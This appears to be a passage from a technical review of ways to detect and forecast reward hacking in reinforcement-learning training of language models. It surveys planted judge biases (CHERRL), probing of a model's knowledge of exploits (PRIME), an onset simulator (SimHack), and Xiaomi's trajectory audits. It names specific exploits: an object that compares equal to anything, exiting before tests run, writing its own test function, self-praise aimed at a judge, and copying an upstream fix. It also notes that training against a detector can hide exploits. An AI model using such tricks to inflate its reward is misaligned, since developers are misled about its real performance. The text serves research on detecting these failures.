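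No published study seems to have tested component curves against these standards by fixing an alarm rule in advance, then measuring lead times and counting misses and false alarms over many runs. The nearest thing is the practical advice in *What Broke & Why*, which recommends that when a run's reward rises while its evaluation scores fall, practitioners look first at the reward components and audit the model's behaviour. This advice uses the curves to diagnose a problem that a held-out measure has already revealed.

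Published curves show that a simple warning rule could easily mislead. In Liu and colleagues' equal-weight maths runs, correctness fell early under both GRPO and GDPO. An alarm triggered by that fall would have come about 300 steps before the second decline under GRPO, but would have been false under GDPO, where correctness recovered.

### A planted flaw with a known onset

Nobody can measure lead time without knowing when exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this by planting the flaw. Its test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), scores every response with two judges and adds the results:

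$$R = J + \alpha b$$

J is one judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the response meets a rubric. The other judge checks for a single irrelevant feature, and b is 1 if it finds that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers call J the clean reward. It is free of the planted bias, but the judge may have other biases. When two of the researchers used the same rubrics to score responses from 24 training steps, their scores differed from J by 0.095 on average.

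They planted four biases, which rewarded particular words, kindly closing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO under each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions). The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It never took up the closing phrases on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there in the first place.

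To define onset, the researchers tracked two signals, each smoothed over five steps. The first was the average bonus, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which at α = 0.5 correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses earning the bonus. The second was the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each of the 12 pairs of thresholds gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both signals meet their thresholds. The researchers took the most common candidate as the onset and used the earliest and latest as its range.

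The table lists the six runs. The odds ratio measures how the feature related to good responses early in training. The last two columns give scores on a benchmark for the same kind of task after training with and without the bonus.

| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Score with bonus | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
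| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Exploitation that starts late can still be severe. In the two runs with a bonus for self-praise, the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus, and these runs lost the most on the benchmarks. Once exploitation began, it spread fast. In every run except the one with the layout bonus, the rewarded feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after onset. The layout was harder to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

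CHERRL's reward combines two components, and the average bonus is the curve for one of them. But the experiment can't show whether that curve predicts onset, because onset is defined partly by the curve crossing a threshold. By onset, roughly one response in five already contains the exploit.

### Why some biases took longer to find

The CHERRL researchers explain the wide spread of onsets by how the feature related to good work at the start. They took all responses from the first 60 steps, counted a response as good if J was above 0.5, and calculated the odds ratio

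$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}/(1-p_{\text{good}})}{p_{\text{bad}}/(1-p_{\text{bad}})}$$

where p_good and p_bad are the shares of good and bad responses that contain the feature. If 10% of bad responses praise themselves, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of good ones do. Rewarding good answers then works against self-praise, and the bonus has to overcome this. At an odds ratio above 1, rewarding good answers also spreads the feature.

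The logit model used earlier for pass-or-fail components gives the same idea in a formula. Let p be the share of responses with the feature, and d the difference in average J between responses with the feature and those without it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the push towards the feature is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\alpha + d)$$

With a bonus of 0.5, changing d from −0.1 to +0.1 makes the push 1.5 times as strong, while raising p from 1% to 5% makes it 4.8 times as strong. So the feature's initial frequency, p, should matter at least as much as d, but the odds ratio doesn't include p.

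Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Without the two self-praise runs, the correlation weakens to −0.4.

A second experiment varied the size of the bonus in two of the settings. The last column lists the step at which the feature's share first reached 20%.

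| Setting | Bonus α | Onset | Odds ratio, 60 steps | Odds ratio, 30 steps | Feature reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 139 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 93 |
| HealthBench, words | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 80 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 171 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 171 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 169 |

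Onset came earlier with a larger bonus in both settings. On HealthBench, the rewarded words also spread sooner. The rewarded layout, however, reached 20% of responses at about step 170 regardless of bonus size. Its earlier onset may come partly from how onset is defined, because a larger bonus needs fewer responses to reach the same average. If the thresholds stayed the same, 27% to 40% of responses had to earn the bonus to reach them at α = 0.3, but only 8% to 12% at α = 1.0.

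The table contradicts the researchers' conclusion that a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset at every bonus size. At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the layout has the higher odds ratio and by far the later onset. With odds ratios from the first 30 steps, the same is true at all three sizes. The comparison uses two datasets, which may differ in other ways, but a developer would need a forecast that works despite such differences.

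The odds ratio would also be impractical as an early warning. It takes 60 steps to collect, and the earliest onset came at step 68. Someone also has to know which feature to count.

### Detectors without the clean score

An ordinary run has no clean curve, because the judge returns one score that includes its biases. That score rises whether the policy writes better answers or adds phrases that those biases favor. A second judge's scores can substitute for the clean curve, as in the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, but other judges may share the bias, and running them takes more compute.

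The CHERRL researchers therefore tested detectors on the kind of information a developer would have. Their own detector is a language model agent that sees the prompts, responses, rubrics, step numbers and total scores. It samples responses from across the run, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down where the count starts to rise. They also gave the same files to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models, and tried a simple monitor that reads three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

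The table shows how far the detectors' estimates were from the reference onsets. Each simple monitor found something in only three runs, so its total covers only those runs.

| Detector | Runs detected | Total error (steps) | Approximate cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | $1.56 |
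| Simple monitor without scores | 3 of 6 | 217 | under $0.01 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 | under $0.01 |

The specialized agent was off by 20 steps on average, and almost all of its estimates fell inside or close to the reference range. Giving the simple monitor the total scores didn't help it find more cases or place them more accurately. The simple monitor's results varied a lot between repeated trials, so this is only weak evidence that total scores are uninformative.

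The agent finds the onset in a finished run by comparing responses from before and after it, so none of these figures is a lead time. A detector running alongside training wouldn't have the later responses. When the researchers limited how many samples and calculations the agent could use, its estimates in several runs moved towards the end of training, where the shortcut is most obvious. In a development trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

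The false alarm rate is also unknown, because all six test runs contained exploitation. A detector that always reported exploitation would have missed none of it. The researchers had two runs in which the policy didn't take up the bonus, but they didn't use them in this test. Even if the agent had reported no exploitation in either run, the result would have been compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

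Some of the agent's explanations were also inaccurate. It described the closing phrases on HealthBench as padding with commentary, and a version using a different model described one of the self-praise runs as a format template. A developer who acted on these explanations might have fixed the wrong part of the judge's instructions.

### Questions for the model in training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for early warning of exploitation in what a model has learned about its reward. They call this knowledge PRIME, after the paper's title. In their main experiment, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The tests had three known flaws that let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or change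 the test configuration. The researchers measured real success with a complete test suite that played no part in the reward.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. For each one, the model answered questions about whether the program solved the task, whether the evaluator would accept it, and how it exploited the tests. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

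| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| Answers about correctness pass a threshold of 0.25 | 27 |
| Answers about acceptance pass the same threshold | 47 |
| Success on the complete tests peaks at 49% | about 100 |
| Answers about the exploit pass the same threshold | 103 |
| PRIME score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| At least 25% of rollouts are exploits in two checks running | 164 |

The PRIME score therefore gave about 40 steps of warning. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe curves they already had, though they report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. The amount of warning also depends on how onset is defined. Exploits made up about 40% of rollouts by step 180, so defining onset as 50% would have given more than 56 steps of warning.

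The PRIME score helped predict later exploitation beyond what the current rate of exploitation showed. Among checkpoints where exploits made up less than 5% of rollouts, the rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low scores, 18% for middle scores and 37% for high scores. Checkpoints that already had a rate of 15% to 30% but a low score had a rate of only 25% later. These figures come from 200 checkpoints from before onset, but checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the sample amounts to far fewer than 200 independent tests.

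Beigi and colleagues also found that about a third of the understanding of exploits the model showed when questioned was absent from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. Measurements of the model's internal activity detected the three kinds of knowledge at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than the questions did.

The PRIME score can stay high after exploitation becomes rare. Around step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training one copy with the complete tests as its reward. Exploits fell from 40% to 6% of rollouts within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. A developer who relied on it would have kept getting warnings about a run whose reward was now sound. Those warnings would still have meant something, because when the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, exploitation returned to 25% in only 22 steps. The score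 measures whether the model could exploit the reward, and repairing the reward doesn't remove that ability.

The method also needs examples of known exploits and a complete test suite to confirm them. A developer who has both could often fix the reward before training, or track success on the complete tests directly. Success on those tests peaked around step 100, before the PRIME score passed its threshold, though a developer would have needed some more training steps to tell a real decline from noise.

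Component curves would have shown nothing wrong in this run. The reward had only one component, the share of flawed tests passed, and it rose to 86% while success on the complete tests fell to 12%.

### A forecast before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict onset before the run starts. They trained Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using a reward with two components:

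$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{compiles}} + 3\,r_{\text{passes}}$$

The second component gives 3 points if the program passes either the real tests or a weaker check that contains a loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the program, and the policy can collect the points by writing its own version of that function. In the others, the weaker check uses only the examples printed in the prompt, so a program can pass by storing their answers. Onset is defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits, which is a later point than the definitions in CHERRL and the PRIME study use.

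Deng and colleagues found that one starting model exploited the tests more often at first than another but took longer to reach onset, so the initial rate of exploitation does not always predict which model will reach onset sooner. For the same starting model, the time to onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

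Exploitation started earlier when there were more rollouts per problem. If an exploit appears in one response in a thousand, a group of 16 rollouts contains it 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 6.2% of the time, so it turns up sooner in training. Exploitation also started earlier when easy problems came first than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct programs compete with the exploits.

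For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and anything else. At each step, it draws a group of outcomes for a problem, normalizes their rewards as GRPO would, and shifts the probabilities for that problem and all the others by amounts learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onsets for the larger one under eight new training setups. To check the predictions, they trained the larger model ten times under each setup.

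| Basis for the forecast | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across setups | Loss for early onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 | 7.9% |
| Five real runs of each setup | 23.5% | 0.67 | 8.3% |

The simulator beat five real runs because five runs give a noisy estimate of the median. The last column scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs reach onset, with a larger penalty for guessing too late. This forecast matters more than the median for deciding how long to train, and the simulator and the five real runs were about equally good at it.

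Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight setups, probably because none of its runs reached onset. The researchers record the last training step for such runs. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems from candidates designed to delay exploitation. In real training, exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and accuracy before that point was slightly better. The ten small runs used for fitting took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves computing time for a developer comparing more than about three setups.

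The forecast covers only exploits that an automatic detector can already recognize, since the simulator learns from runs in which every rollout is labeled. It also assumes that the new run draws on the same problems. Like the PRIME score, it can help a developer predict when a known flaw will take over, but not detect a flaw that nobody has noticed.

### Anomalies and audits

In 2022, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark aimed at developing a detector that needs no list of known exploits. The benchmark supplies a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and a detector must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. Their own detectors measured how far a policy's actions differed from the trusted policy's in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

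Each detector's score is how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. One measure of distance scored 88.9% on a traffic task with a wrong weight but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but only 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector in the main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task. The benchmark also uses finished policies, so even a perfect score would not show how early a detector could warn of exploitation.

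The same paper gives a reason not to rely on the correlation between training reward and true reward as a warning of exploitation. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across a policy's episodes in four environments. In three of them, it stayed positive even when training had raised the training reward and lowered the true reward. The correlation was weaker after training than near the start, but still high.

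At least one laboratory, Xiaomi, relies on reading what its agents do. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on two large models trained mainly for coding and other agent tasks, describes a search for exploits that begins before training. A separate agent tried to cheat in each training environment. Xiaomi removed the leaks the agent found and had it try again until it could find no more. This revealed many ways to cheat that Xiaomi hadn't seen in earlier training.

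During training, Xiaomi regularly audited saved trajectories for new shortcuts and used the findings to repair the environments. On most coding tasks, a grading agent also compared the attempts in each group and set an attempt's reward to zero if it confirmed that the solution depended on a leaked or outside answer. But training against a detector can produce a policy whose exploits the detector misses, which makes the detector less useful as a monitor.

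Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of trajectories for both models throughout the run. That figure excludes any exploits the auditors missed, and Xiaomi doesn't estimate how many there were. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% of a full batch would still be 500 trajectories. Batches this large are also a reason not to apply lead times from small experiments. Deng and colleagues usually sampled 256 rollouts per step, so a single step at Xiaomi contains almost a hundred times as many chances to find and reinforce an exploit.

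### Between components and inside them

A component's curve doesn't show whether reward came from real improvement or from a flaw in the check. At the end of the PRIME run, the model scored 86% on the flawed tests, but only about 12 of those 86 points reflected real success. The curve would have looked the same if the model had really solved 86% of the problems.

Component curves can help when an exploit makes the policy worse at something another component measures. If a search agent raises its grounding score by copying retrieved text and its answers get worse, the grounding curve rises while the correctness curve stalls or falls, as long as the correctness check is sound. Developers can't tell from the curves whether the policy is exploiting the grounding score or really improving grounding but losing too much correctness, but the divergence helps them decide where to look.

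When the flaw lies inside one component, there may be no divergence at all.

| What the policy does | What the component curves show | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens answers and gets more of them wrong | Length rises, correctness falls | The curves themselves |
| Writes its own test function | Compiling and passing can both rise | Tests that the policy can't replace |
| Praises its own answer to please a judge | The judge's score rises | Another judge, or reading the responses |
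| Installs a newer version of the software and copies the fix | Tests passed rises | An audit of the agent's actions |

The last row is a real case from Xiaomi's report. The agent had to fix a bug in an old version of a testing tool, and it downloaded a release that already contained the developers' fix. The copied fix could pass every test, so more correctness checks of the same kind would have raised the total reward without exposing the shortcut.

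Splitting a reward into more components can expose some flaws. In CHERRL, a developer who logged the two judges separately would have seen the self-praise bonus climb from near zero after hundreds of steps while the rubric score stalled or fell. But a developer who didn't know the second judge's instructions could mistake the same curve for a skill the model had been slow to learn.
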